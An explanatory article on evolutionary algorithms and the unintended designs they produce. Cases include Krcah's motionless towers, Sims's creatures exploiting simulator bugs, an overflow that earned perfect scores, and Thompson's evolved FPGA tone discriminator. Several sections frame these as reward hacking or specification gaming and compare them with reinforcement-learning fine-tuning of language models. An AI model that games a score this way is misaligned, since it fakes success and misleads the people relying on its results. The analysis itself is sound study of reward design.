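# Surprising Designs from Evolutionary Algorithms and Their Lessons for Reward Design

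## How evolutionary search works and what it rewards

An evolutionary algorithm searches by scoring a population of candidates, keeping the better ones, making varied copies of them and repeating the process. The computer scientist Peter Krcah used one to breed simulated creatures for jumping, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that some of his runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

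Engineers use evolutionary algorithms to design lenses, circuits, antennas, robot gaits and computer programs, and biologists use them to study evolution under controlled conditions. In engineering, a person decides how to describe and score candidate designs, and the algorithm produces the designs.

The method predates cheap computing. In June 1964 students at the Technical University of Berlin put a jointed plate in a stream of turbulent air and looked for the shape with the least drag. At each step they changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new setting unless it was worse than the old one (Beyer and Schwefel 2002, *Evolution strategies*; Schwefel was one of the students). This beat two standard methods from numerical mathematics. The students then used it to design a nozzle for flashing hot water into steam, and found an odd-looking shape that outperformed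 every other known one. Nobody understood the flow behind it until some time later. Meanwhile John Holland, at the University of Michigan, was developing genetic algorithms, in which a population of candidates exchange parts as well as mutate. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest 1993) treats that exchange within a population as Holland's major innovation. From the late 1980s researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, began using the same algorithms as models of nature.

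### The loop, worked by hand

Holland's basic procedure starts with a random population and scores every member. It then uses the scores to choose parents and makes a new population from them by crossover and mutation. Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the pieces, and mutation changes a few symbols at random. The procedure then repeats from the scoring step, and each pass is called a generation.

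Mutation and crossover change an encoded description, the genotype. The algorithm scores the phenotype, the body, circuit or program that the computer builds from that description. The encoding matters a good deal. In *Genetic Algorithms*, an account for general readers, Holland notes that random changes to the text of a Fortran program rarely produce a valid program, so he looked for a code in which altered strings would still mean something.

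In a simple example, each candidate is a string of six bits, and the fitness function (the rule that turns a candidate into a score) counts the 1s. In each generation, the two highest scorers in a population of four survive and produce two children, one of which has a single mutation.

| | Strings, with scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 110110 (4), 001011 (3), 000101 (2), 010000 (1) | 2.5 |
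| After one generation | 111011 (5), 110110 (4), 001011 (3), 100110 (3) | 3.75 |
| After two generations | 111111 (6), 111011 (5), 110110 (4), 110011 (4) | 4.75 |

In the first generation, the parents are 110110 and 001011. A cut after the second bit gives the children 111011 and 000110, and a mutation turns the second child into 100110. Then 111011 and 110110 become the parents. A cut after the third bit gives 111110 and 110011, and a mutation flips the last bit of 111110, which completes the row of 1s. The mutation had a one in six chance of hitting that bit, and flipping any other bit would have lowered the child's score to 4. Real runs use larger populations and many more generations, and Holland gives a typical mutation rate of about one symbol in 10,000.

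Both parents stayed in the population alongside their children, so the best score could never fall. Carrying the best candidates over unchanged is called elitism. Evolution strategies come in a "plus" form, where parents compete with their offspring for a place, and a "comma" form, which discards the parents even when they are better than all their offspring. Beyer and Schwefel explain that discarding them was meant to help a population adjust the size of its own mutations. At worst, a plus strategy stagnates, while a comma strategy can move away from the optimum. Elitism also matters for the towers because a candidate that scores highest for a bad reason stays at the top until another outscores it.

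Selection pressure is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of leaving offspring. One method assigns offspring in proportion to fitness. In the starting population above, the four strings would get 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the offspring. If a scoring fault gave the top string 400 points instead of 4, its share would jump to over 98 percent. Rank-based selection uses only the order of the scores, so with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the top string would still get 40 percent. Ranking slows the takeover by a string with an abnormally high score but doesn't prevent it, because that string still comes first in every round.

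### Getting stuck, and why partial credit matters

Counting 1s is an easy problem because every correct bit raises the score. Many problems have local optima, candidates that score higher than all their near neighbours but are still far from the best. In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that his search could stop at points on a simple ridge-shaped test function where every adjacent position was worse, because his mutations made the larger jumps it needed improbable or impossible. He and his colleagues moved to continuous variables and bell-curve mutations, which make mostly small changes and occasionally a big one.

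A worse case is a landscape with no slope. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built one to study how learning affects evolution, and Mitchell and Forrest describe the result. Each candidate was a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 on-off settings, about a million, was correct. All other settings were equally worthless, so selection could not favor partly correct networks, and evolution alone never found the answer. Hinton and Nowlan then let a genotype leave some connections open. Each network got 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and it scored higher the fewer guesses it needed. Partial solutions could now earn a higher score, because a network with ten connections right and ten open has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each guess, or about a 62 percent chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries. By Mitchell and Forrest's account, the search then found networks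 with all 20 connections correctly fixed.

A yes-or-no test for jumping would probably have given nearly every random creature a zero, so Krcah needed a measure that rose gradually, and height was an obvious one. Graded measures make the search possible, but they usually only approximate what the designer wants, and a candidate can sometimes score higher without getting closer to it.

### Breeding, and selection with no target

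The process so far resembles animal breeding, in that someone decides which trait counts and the fitness function applies that decision automatically. But selection can also happen in a computer without a stated goal. Lehman and colleagues describe systems in which digital organisms compete for processor time, storage space or artificial nutrients. Some last long enough to reproduce and others disappear, without any code ranking them.

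Mitchell and Forrest call the breeder's kind of fitness exogenous, meaning imposed from outside, and the other kind endogenous. Their example of endogenous fitness is a model by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which agents moved around a grid containing food and predators. Agents gained energy by eating, died if their energy ran too low, and could reproduce if they had enough. In such a model, "fitness" only describes how well an agent did at leaving descendants.

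Open-ended evolution begins with dropping the search's target. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (2016) roughly defines open-endedness as "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". The ecologist Thomas Ray argued for dropping the target in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), writing that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection" because its organisms are not free to "invent their own fitness functions".

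The Berlin nozzle is some evidence against the strongest reading of Ray's argument, since it came from a search with a fixed target and nobody had imagined its shape beforehand. The argument seems more convincing as a claim about how long novelty can continue, because a population that has solved a fixed problem has little left to improve. Removing the target does not guarantee complex behaviour. *Creativity in Evolution* traces systems without a high-level goal back to Nils Barricelli's work in 1957, and some of the early ones showed interesting ecological dynamics but little complex behaviour. Someone also still has to write the rules of the simulated world, and those rules can permit ways of surviving that their author never considered.

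### Goal, specification and evaluator

When a designer does have a target, we should distinguish the goal from the specification and the evaluator. The goal is what the designer has in mind, and the specification is the goal as written into the scoring. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including the fitness function and any simulator, test suite, instruments or physical setting it relies on.

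Krcah wanted to evolve jumping, but his specification was the maximum height of the centre of gravity. The towers met it without jumping, and they would have scored highest even in a flawless simulator.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Candidates scored better if they put less mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. But some applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Lehman and colleagues report that these candidates received perfect scores. The scoring criterion was sensible and the fault lay in the evaluator's arithmetic, so rewording the specification would not have been the natural repair.

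Holland's article says that to weed out bad sorting programs, one need only check that each number in the output is larger than the one before. A program that always returns an empty list would pass this check, as would one that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever its input. A correct sorting program would fail it if the input contained the same number twice.

An exploit is a candidate that scores well in a way the designer did not intend and would reject. AI researchers call the general phenomenon reward hacking or specification gaming. It is related to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. An unintended design that the designer welcomes is not an exploit. Nobody intended the shape of the Berlin nozzle, for example, but its makers were delighted with it.

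### How a program can surprise its author

A program is a list of unambiguous instructions, but Lehman and colleagues point out that for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible designs. The six-bit example has 64 possible strings, which a reader could check by hand, but a design with 100 on-off choices has more than 10^30 variants, so the programmer who wrote the loop and the test has looked at almost none of the candidates.

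Unstated assumptions account for much of the rest. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that performed twice as well as designs an earlier study had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. An optical engineer would have ruled that out without thinking, which is presumably why the requirements didn't limit thickness. A result like this seems obvious once explained, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight leads readers to underrate the original surprise.

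### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the main way to fine-tune large language models against a score, also selects behaviour by its results. A learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. There is typically one learner rather than a population. The training procedure estimates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's weights that should raise the expected reward, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions.

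Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning also assign credit differently. An evolutionary algorithm that breeds game players has each one play several games unchanged and then scores it as a whole, so a win counts in favour of its entire strategy, including its plans for positions that never came up. Many reinforcement learning methods can credit particular moves. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a textbook section, describes the alternative as learning after every action and notes that this can be far more efficient, though evolution sometimes finds creative solutions that other methods miss. The reward is the only information either method has about the designer's goal, so both can end up with an exploit.

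Some recent work sits between the two. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by making 30 copies of a model in each round, adding random noise to every weight of each copy, and scoring the copies' answers. The model then moves toward the noise that did well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

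Here θ is the full set of weights, N is the number of copies, ε_n is the noise added to copy n, Z_n is that copy's score relative to the round's average (in standard deviations), and α sets the size of the step. The population consists of noisy copies of one central model, and no copy survives the round. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) mixes the approaches further by using noisy copies to supply varied answers, then training a single student model on those answers with a reinforcement-style update.

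On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, Qiu and colleagues raised one three-billion-weight model from 10.0 to 60.5 percent accuracy, while their best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5 percent. They also found less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning when they trained models to give concise answers. Their explanation is that the method maximises the average reward over the whole cloud, so an exploit that depends on a precise setting of the weights earns little (*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the same objective for evolution strategies). This is plausible for delicate exploits, but averaging should protect much less against exploits that survive small changes. Krcah's towers seem to be of this second kind, since a slightly altered tower is still tall.

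## Karl Sims's virtual creatures and the evolved robots that followed

Krcah's jumpers belong to a line of work that Karl Sims began in 1994 at Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers. Sims evolved creatures made of blocks that swam, crawled and hopped in a simulated three-dimensional world. His algorithm designed each creature's body and control system together, whereas earlier researchers had evolved ways to move stick figures drawn by a person. He showed the creatures in a four-minute video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), and Lehman and colleagues still count them among the most iconic products of digital evolution.

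### How a genotype grows into a creature

Sims's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node gives a rigid block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent, and how far that joint can bend. Each arrow specifies where on the parent's surface the next block goes, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. The program starts at a root node and follows the arrows, adding a block at each step. An arrow can lead back to the node it came from, in which case a number stored in the node limits how many times the block repeats.

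A graph with only two nodes, a segment and a leg, can describe a body with four segments and eight legs. The segment node has an arrow to itself, with a limit of four, and two arrows to the leg node, one of them mirrored. A single mutation to the leg node can lengthen all eight legs, and raising the limit to five adds another segment with its own pair of legs. If the genotype listed every block separately, the same changes would take many mutations that happened to match.

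The control system sits inside the same graph. Each body node contains a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors (the outputs that apply force at a joint), so copying a leg also copies the circuit that moves it. The copies can exchange signals with neighbouring parts. A separate set of neurons, which belongs to no part and appears only once, makes central coordination possible. Krcah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), later found that creatures could evolve to follow a light without central coordination.

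Sims's neurons could compute any of 23 functions, including sums, thresholds, memory and two kinds of oscillator, so a creature's brain looked more like a small program than a typical neural network. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. A joint's maximum force grew with the cross-section of the blocks it connected, while their mass grew with volume, so large creatures were weak for their weight, as large animals are. Sims admitted that it could be hard to work out how an evolved circuit functioned, or whether all of it did anything, but he thought a main benefit of evolution was that nobody needed to understand the circuits.

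### What Sims rewarded and what evolved

For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, added water resistance and rewarded speed. He measured distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles scored poorly, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so a creature that pushed off once and coasted would score lower than one that kept swimming. For walking, he turned gravity back on, added a floor with friction and rewarded horizontal speed. He scored jumpers by the greatest height their lowest part reached. For light-following, he ran several trials with the light in different places and averaged how fast the creature approached it.

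A run usually started with 300 random genotypes. Each creature had perhaps ten simulated seconds to perform. The best fifth then survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with higher scorers producing more. About 40 percent of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, another 30 percent came from crossover, and the rest came from grafting, which connects part of one parent's graph to the other's.

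On a 32-processor CM-5, a Thinking Machines supercomputer, 100 generations took around three hours and involved up to 30,000 tests, or about 83 hours of simulated time. To save computation, Sims stopped tests of creatures that weren't moving or were doing clearly worse than earlier survivors. He also started each new generation without waiting for the slowest simulations to finish. This probably gave an advantage to bodies that were quick to simulate, although no fitness function included computing time.

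The creatures in the video come from many separate runs of 50 to 100 generations each, though they can appear to share one world. Sims used separate runs because a single population tended to converge on one design. He picked the most successful creature from each run, and sometimes used the ones he liked to start another.

The swimmers included simple paddlers and tail-waggers, creatures with a pair of matching flippers or many of them, and long water snakes that moved in waves. Sims used "walking" loosely. Many of his land creatures shuffled or hobbled, and some rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. Others moved like inchworms, crawled on leg-like limbs or bounded along by raising and lowering their arms. Sims also put a water snake on land and evolved it further until it crawled. The creatures evolved for jumping were less varied. Some light-followers evolved steering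 fins, though others failed to turn when the light was in certain positions.

### Falling over, twitching and popping into the air

Sims's early attempts to evolve walking creatures failed. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that he first scored creatures by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Selection favoured tall, rigid bodies that fell over. When a rigid column topples about its base, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the column's height, so a taller body scores higher without any coordination. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further.

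Sims fixed this by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest stable height, and only then starting to score it. Tall bodies were still allowed, but they could no longer use the energy of their starting position. The same problem arose when he evolved pairs of creatures to compete for a cube, because a tall creature could win by falling on it. He again let the bodies settle, and also placed each creature behind a slanting plane so that taller ones had to start further from the cube.

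The swimmers exploited a fault in the simulator. It originally used Euler's method, which computes each step of a motion as if the current speeds and forces stayed constant until the next step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones. In the textbook case of a mass on a spring, each Euler step multiplies the total energy by

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01 percent per step. If it is 0.5, the energy grows by 25 percent per step. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but this is presumably why the ones that twitched small body parts very quickly got "free energy" and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator he described in 1994 used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when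 necessary.

The jumpers benefited from a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Sims fixed the bug, and later runs produced creatures that jumped within the laws of physics.

These two stories are best documented in the 2018 collection, written long after the events. In 1994 Sims described the falling creatures but otherwise gave only a general warning that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find any energy leak or rounding error. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. His video page also links to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

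### Rebuilding the system

In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that even rewarding forward movement was surprisingly difficult. When they scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved, many swimmers gave one push and then drifted to a halt. These swimmers outscored almost everything else in the early generations and took over the population, and no easy mutations then led to repeated strokes. Giving extra weight to speed late in the trial, as Sims had done, helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

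Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures began tightly folded and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. They tried other measures, such as the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least. They thought a careful enough fitness function could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour. But they had wanted to get a creature from a short, high-level request, and each added condition made the request longer and more detailed.

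Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures evolved movements with forces too large for the physics engine to handle, and their bodies exploded. The researchers counted the engine's warnings during each test and stopped any creature that caused too many. Thomas Ray used the same engine but chose parents by eye, and he did not regard such physics errors as exploits. He deliberately kept creatures whose parts flew apart, as long as they came back together, because he liked how they looked.

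### Krcah's two measures of a jump

Krcah used a method adapted from NEAT, an algorithm for evolving neural networks. NEAT starts with small structures, lets them grow, and protects new kinds from immediate competition with established ones. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) extends those ideas to whole bodies, but the method did not change how a jump was defined.

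Besides the motionless towers, Krcah's original centre-of-gravity score produced some creatures around 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. To rule out the towers, he instead scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still would get almost nothing.

Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. The foot had been the lowest block at the start, so the creature received credit for the height of its own body.

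Sims's jumping score can be compared with Krcah's by writing z_i(t) for the height of block i at time t, z_cg(t) for the height of the centre of gravity, and k for the block that starts lowest:

| Score | Formula | What it overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Krcah, centre of gravity | max over t of z_cg(t) | Standing towers |
| Krcah, starting block | max over t of z_k(t) | Top-heavy poles that flip over |
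| Sims, lowest part | max over t of [min over i of z_i(t)] | Neither of these |

Sims's version measures the height of the creature's lowest part at every moment. A tower's base never leaves the floor, and a flipping pole has its head near the floor by the time its foot is high up, so both would score close to zero. This seems to specify jumping much better, because it requires the whole body to be off the ground at once. But it wouldn't have protected Sims from his collision bug, because when a simulator throws a creature into the air, the creature's lowest part is far above the floor.

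### Cheney's shrinking robots

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) wrote that nearly two decades of work had produced nothing obviously more complex or natural than Sims's creatures. They suggested that rigid parts might be one reason, and instead evolved soft robots made of small cells of several materials.

Lehman and colleagues describe how robots evolved to exploit a flaw in Nick Cheney's simulator. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Selection then favoured robots of only a few cells. With such long steps, their bottom cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward push that created energy out of nothing, and the robot vibrated quickly across the ground.

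The fix increased damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed how the time step was calculated. The underlying problem was that a candidate robot's body determined how accurately the simulator tested it. A fixed, coarse time step might also have let robots sink into the floor, but it would not have given smaller robots an advantage.

### From the screen to the floor: GOLEM

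A simulator's errors matter more when an engineer wants to build the winning design. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a design evolved in simulation runs in the real world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are hard to model.

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, connected evolution to a 3D printer. Their software, GOLEM, began each run with 200 robots that had no parts. Mutations added, removed and altered bars, joints, artificial neurons and actuators that lengthened or shortened a bar. Each robot's score was the net distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Several tens of generations usually passed before any robot moved, because movement required at least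 a neuron with a changing output connected to an actuator. Runs typically lasted 300 to 600 generations.

They limited the simulation to slow movement in which the robot would be stable if frozen at any moment. This ruled out jumping, but slow movement is easier to reproduce in reality. They also added noise, partly to cover differences between the simulator and the world. A program turned selected winners into solid models. The printer built each one in a single piece, including its ball joints, and people snapped in the motors.

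Lipson and Pollack built three robots. The physical distances here are adjusted for the smaller size of the printed machines:

| Robot | Simulated distance | Physical distance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron, which pushes a bar against the floor | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | nearly 100% |
| Arrow, whose side limbs alternate with its centre | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher, a raised body that ratchets itself along | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

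The paper states that the machines "faithfully reproduced" the behaviour of their virtual ancestors. That is fair for the way they moved, but two of the three travelled less than half as far as they had in simulation, because the simulated friction was unrealistic and their limbs slipped. The pusher was by far the best robot in simulation, but the tetrahedron, which had been the worst, went furthest on a real floor. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but we should expect this result when a search rewards simulated distance and the friction model is wrong, because some of the highest-scoring designs will be those that gain most from the error.

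The arrow was also surprisingly symmetrical, although the code neither specified nor rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggested that symmetrical machines move in straighter lines and so cover more net distance. When they ran GOLEM on a parallel computer, simple robots finished their tests sooner and therefore reproduced more often than complex ones. This biased the search toward simplicity, which the fitness function did not reward. They noted that testing a whole generation before breeding the next would have avoided this bias.

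### Jakobi's noise

Nick Jakobi and his colleagues at the University of Sussex had already studied how to keep evolution from relying on a simulator's peculiarities. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. The body was fixed, so only the controller evolved. They built the simulator from measurements of the real robot's sensors and wheels, and ran it with no noise, with the measured amount, and with double that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp.

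The researchers then loaded the evolved networks into the real robot and marked, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

| Average match with reality | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level did best on both tasks. The people who ran the experiment assigned the marks subjectively, so small differences don't mean much. The individual failures are more informative. Without noise, one simulated robot always turned exactly 90 degrees, which kept it going around the arena indefinitely with a good score. The real Khepera never turned by exactly the same amount twice, so it drifted off the route and hit things because its network didn't respond to objects on one side.

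A lamp-seeking robot evolved with double noise depended on that noise, though people often remember this work as advice to add noise. Its two light sensors each drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive both wheels forward. In simulation, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both signals over the threshold, and the robot advanced. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its behaviour scored 2 out of 10 for how well it matched the simulation.

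Noise also affected the quality of the strategies. Without noise, a controller could do very well from one starting position and very badly from another, and with only two trials per test, its score depended heavily on luck. Jakobi and colleagues found that measured noise produced both the best average behaviour and the best transfer, though they thought this was probably a coincidence.

Jakobi later developed what he called minimal simulations. The designer first lists the features of the world that the desired behaviour needs. The simulation models only those features, roughly, and varies them at random between trials, so a successful controller has to tolerate errors in the model. Incidental features of the simulation also vary at random, by larger amounts if necessary, so that a controller relying on them cannot score well consistently.

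In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the approach to a robot about 30 centimetres long with eight legs and 16 motors. A full simulation would have needed to predict what happens when legs collide or the belly drags on the floor. Jakobi left such details out, reasoning that a robot walking properly never gets into those situations.

His model of walking was crude. For each side of the robot, it added up how far each leg moved, multiplied by how close that leg was to the ground. If two legs near the ground each move 0.1 units in the useful direction, with a weight of 0.8, and two raised legs each move 0.1 units the other way, with a weight of 0.2, that side moves

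$$2(0.1 \times 0.8) - 2(0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.12$$

The calculation is wrong to treat a raised leg as slowing the robot. But a robot scores highest under it by keeping the legs that are moving the wrong way as high as possible and the others firmly down, which is also how to walk in reality. Penalties for instability and for dragging the belly steered evolution away from situations that Jakobi had not modelled. The simulator could therefore be very inaccurate about failed walking, as long as failed walking never scored well.

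Reliable controllers evolved on almost every run, within around 3,500 generations. This took about 14 hours of computing, compared with more than 11 weeks for tests on the real machine. By Jakobi's account, the robot then walked, turned away from objects and backed away from those it bumped into. He gave no measurements of the transfer because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions. He also found that the simulation needed no added random variation in this case, because the difference between a smooth walk and a slightly jerky one didn't matter. Jakobi acknowledged that the approach may be no use when nobody can tell in advance what successful behaviour will involve, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to evolve an unfamiliar way of moving.

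### Xenobots and soft machines

Researchers have also built physical versions of soft robots evolved in simulation. Lipson, for example, shows an untethered robot that a team evolved with a single actuating material and then made from pressurised foam. Xenobots, by contrast, are made of living tissue.

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved simulated clumps of two kinds of block, one passive and one that contracted rhythmically. For locomotion, they scored each design by the distance it travelled. They retested good designs with random changes to the timing of the contractions, kept the ones that still worked, and dropped shapes too difficult to build. They then made some of the remaining designs by hand from frog embryo cells, using skin cells for the passive blocks and heart muscle for the contracting ones.

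The finished organisms were less than a millimetre across and moved around a dish under their own power. They stopped making progress when the researchers turned them onto their backs, which is evidence that their movement depended on the evolved shape and was not just what any clump of beating heart cells would do. The selection took place entirely in the computer and the cells had ordinary frog DNA, although news stories often called xenobots evolved life forms.

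*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), from the same team, used spheres of frog cells that swam by beating tiny hairs called cilia. When the researchers surrounded the spheres with loose stem cells, the spheres pushed some of the cells into piles, and large enough piles developed into new swimming spheres. The process soon died out. An evolutionary algorithm then searched in simulation for a parent shape that would keep the copying going longer, and found one like a thick letter C. When the researchers built parents in this shape, these parents sustained more rounds of copying than the spheres had. Calling them "self-replicating robots" is generous, because the offspring did not inherit the C shape and the researchers had to supply the loose cells.

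### Evolution alongside gradients

Some of the newest methods for automatically designing robot bodies do not use evolution. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) used a simulator that calculates how each small change to a body would affect the distance it travels. Their program followed this gradient to revise a single design, much as reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights. It turned a block that could not walk into a legged walker in ten attempts, which took less than a minute on a laptop. The team then cast the design in silicone, and the resulting robot walked when powered with air.

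Gradients can't easily handle a change such as adding a limb, because there is no halfway point between having the limb and not having it. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) therefore combined gradients with evolution. They used gradients to train one controller to drive many different simulated bodies. Evolution then added, removed and recombined body parts, and they could test each new body immediately with the trained controller instead of training one from scratch.

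When they trained the shared controller and evolved the bodies at the same time, the population converged on similar bodies that were easy for one controller to steer, a failure they call diversity collapse. Starting with a trained controller produced a variety of good designs, and continuing to train it on the current population during evolution increased that variety.

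## Adrian Thompson's evolved tone discriminator

Lipson and Pollack's robots performed worse on a real floor because the simulator that scored them modeled friction incorrectly. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, worked without a simulator. He evolved circuits on a physical chip and scored each one by the voltage it produced. According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, Hugo de Garis had named this approach intrinsic evolution, as opposed to extrinsic evolution, which uses simulation.

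Thompson's best-known circuit distinguishes a low tone from a high one without using a clock. His measurements support weaker versions of two claims that popular accounts often make: that the circuit worked only on one chip at one temperature, and that nobody knows how it worked.

### The chip and the task

Engineers usually divide a circuit into modules that interact as little as possible, and they synchronise the parts to a clock. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, argued that these rules exist because people could not otherwise analyse their designs. A search that only measures behaviour doesn't need them. The paper also describes a robot whose evolved controller kept it away from walls by turning sonar echoes directly into motor pulses, using 32 bits of memory and a few one-bit storage elements.

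For the next step, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit changes when a computer loads new settings into its memory. His was a pre-release Xilinx XC6216 with 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, which come from its four neighbours. On each side, it can send out either its own result or a signal that arrived from another side. All connections run one way, so no combination of settings, even a random one, can damage the chip.

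Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) that he used only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each of the 100 cells took 18 bits to describe, so a genotype had 1,800 bits and there were about 10^542 possible circuits.

The task was to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can count ticks during each wave. Thompson supplied no clock and no external resistors or capacitors that could have served as a timer. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a line of all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone stays high for 50,000 nanoseconds at a time.

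### Settings of the search

Thompson began with 50 random bit strings. In each generation he kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover happened with probability 0.7, and each string received 2.7 mutations on average.

That is about one mutation per 670 bits, roughly 15 times the rate Holland called typical. The reasoning came from Inman Harvey, a colleague at Sussex. If mutation is too frequent, a population loses good designs faster than selection can restore them. Thompson and colleagues borrow a formula from molecular biology for the highest safe rate per bit:

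$$m = \frac{\ln \sigma}{l}$$

Here l is the length of the genotype and σ measures how strongly selection favours the best string over the rest. If σ is 2, the limit is about 0.7 mutations per genotype. But mutations in bits that have no effect do no harm, so if only a quarter of the bits matter, 2.7 mutations per genotype put about 0.7 in those bits. The 1995 paper recommended between 1 and 5 per genotype, and Thompson settled on 2.7 after a little experimentation.

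Harvey also expected a population of near-identical strings to keep improving, whereas in conventional theory such convergence marked the end of a useful search. In Thompson's run, the strings had become very similar before the scores began to rise. Gordon and Bentley write that later analysis found the population drifting through neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged. For example, if a two-bit string scores only when both bits are 1, changing it from 00 to 01 doesn't raise its score but leaves it one mutation away from success.

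### Designing the score

Before each test, Thompson reset the chip so that nothing left over from the previous circuit could influence the result. He then played five half-second bursts of each tone, without gaps and in a new random order every time. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, which makes no difference when selection depends on rank, the score was

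$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where i_t is the integrator's reading for burst t, S₁ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ the set of 10 kHz bursts. The constants are k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. In effect, the formula rewards a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, had failed. A circuit whose output dips slightly more often for one tone than for the other has begun to distinguish them, but a threshold can easily hide the difference. The integrator measured it, which let selection favor partial progress, much as Hinton and Nowlan's open connections had.

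The two constants ensured that a circuit that simply connects its input to its output scored zero. Such a circuit does nothing useful, and its average output voltage should be the same for both tones. But the integrator had small errors that depended on frequency, and the constants imply that a copied 1 kHz tone read about 0.7 percent higher than a copied 10 kHz tone. With both constants set to 1, copying therefore earned a small score, and Thompson found that these circuits became a local optimum that evolution could not escape. He measured the bias and chose the constants to cancel it.

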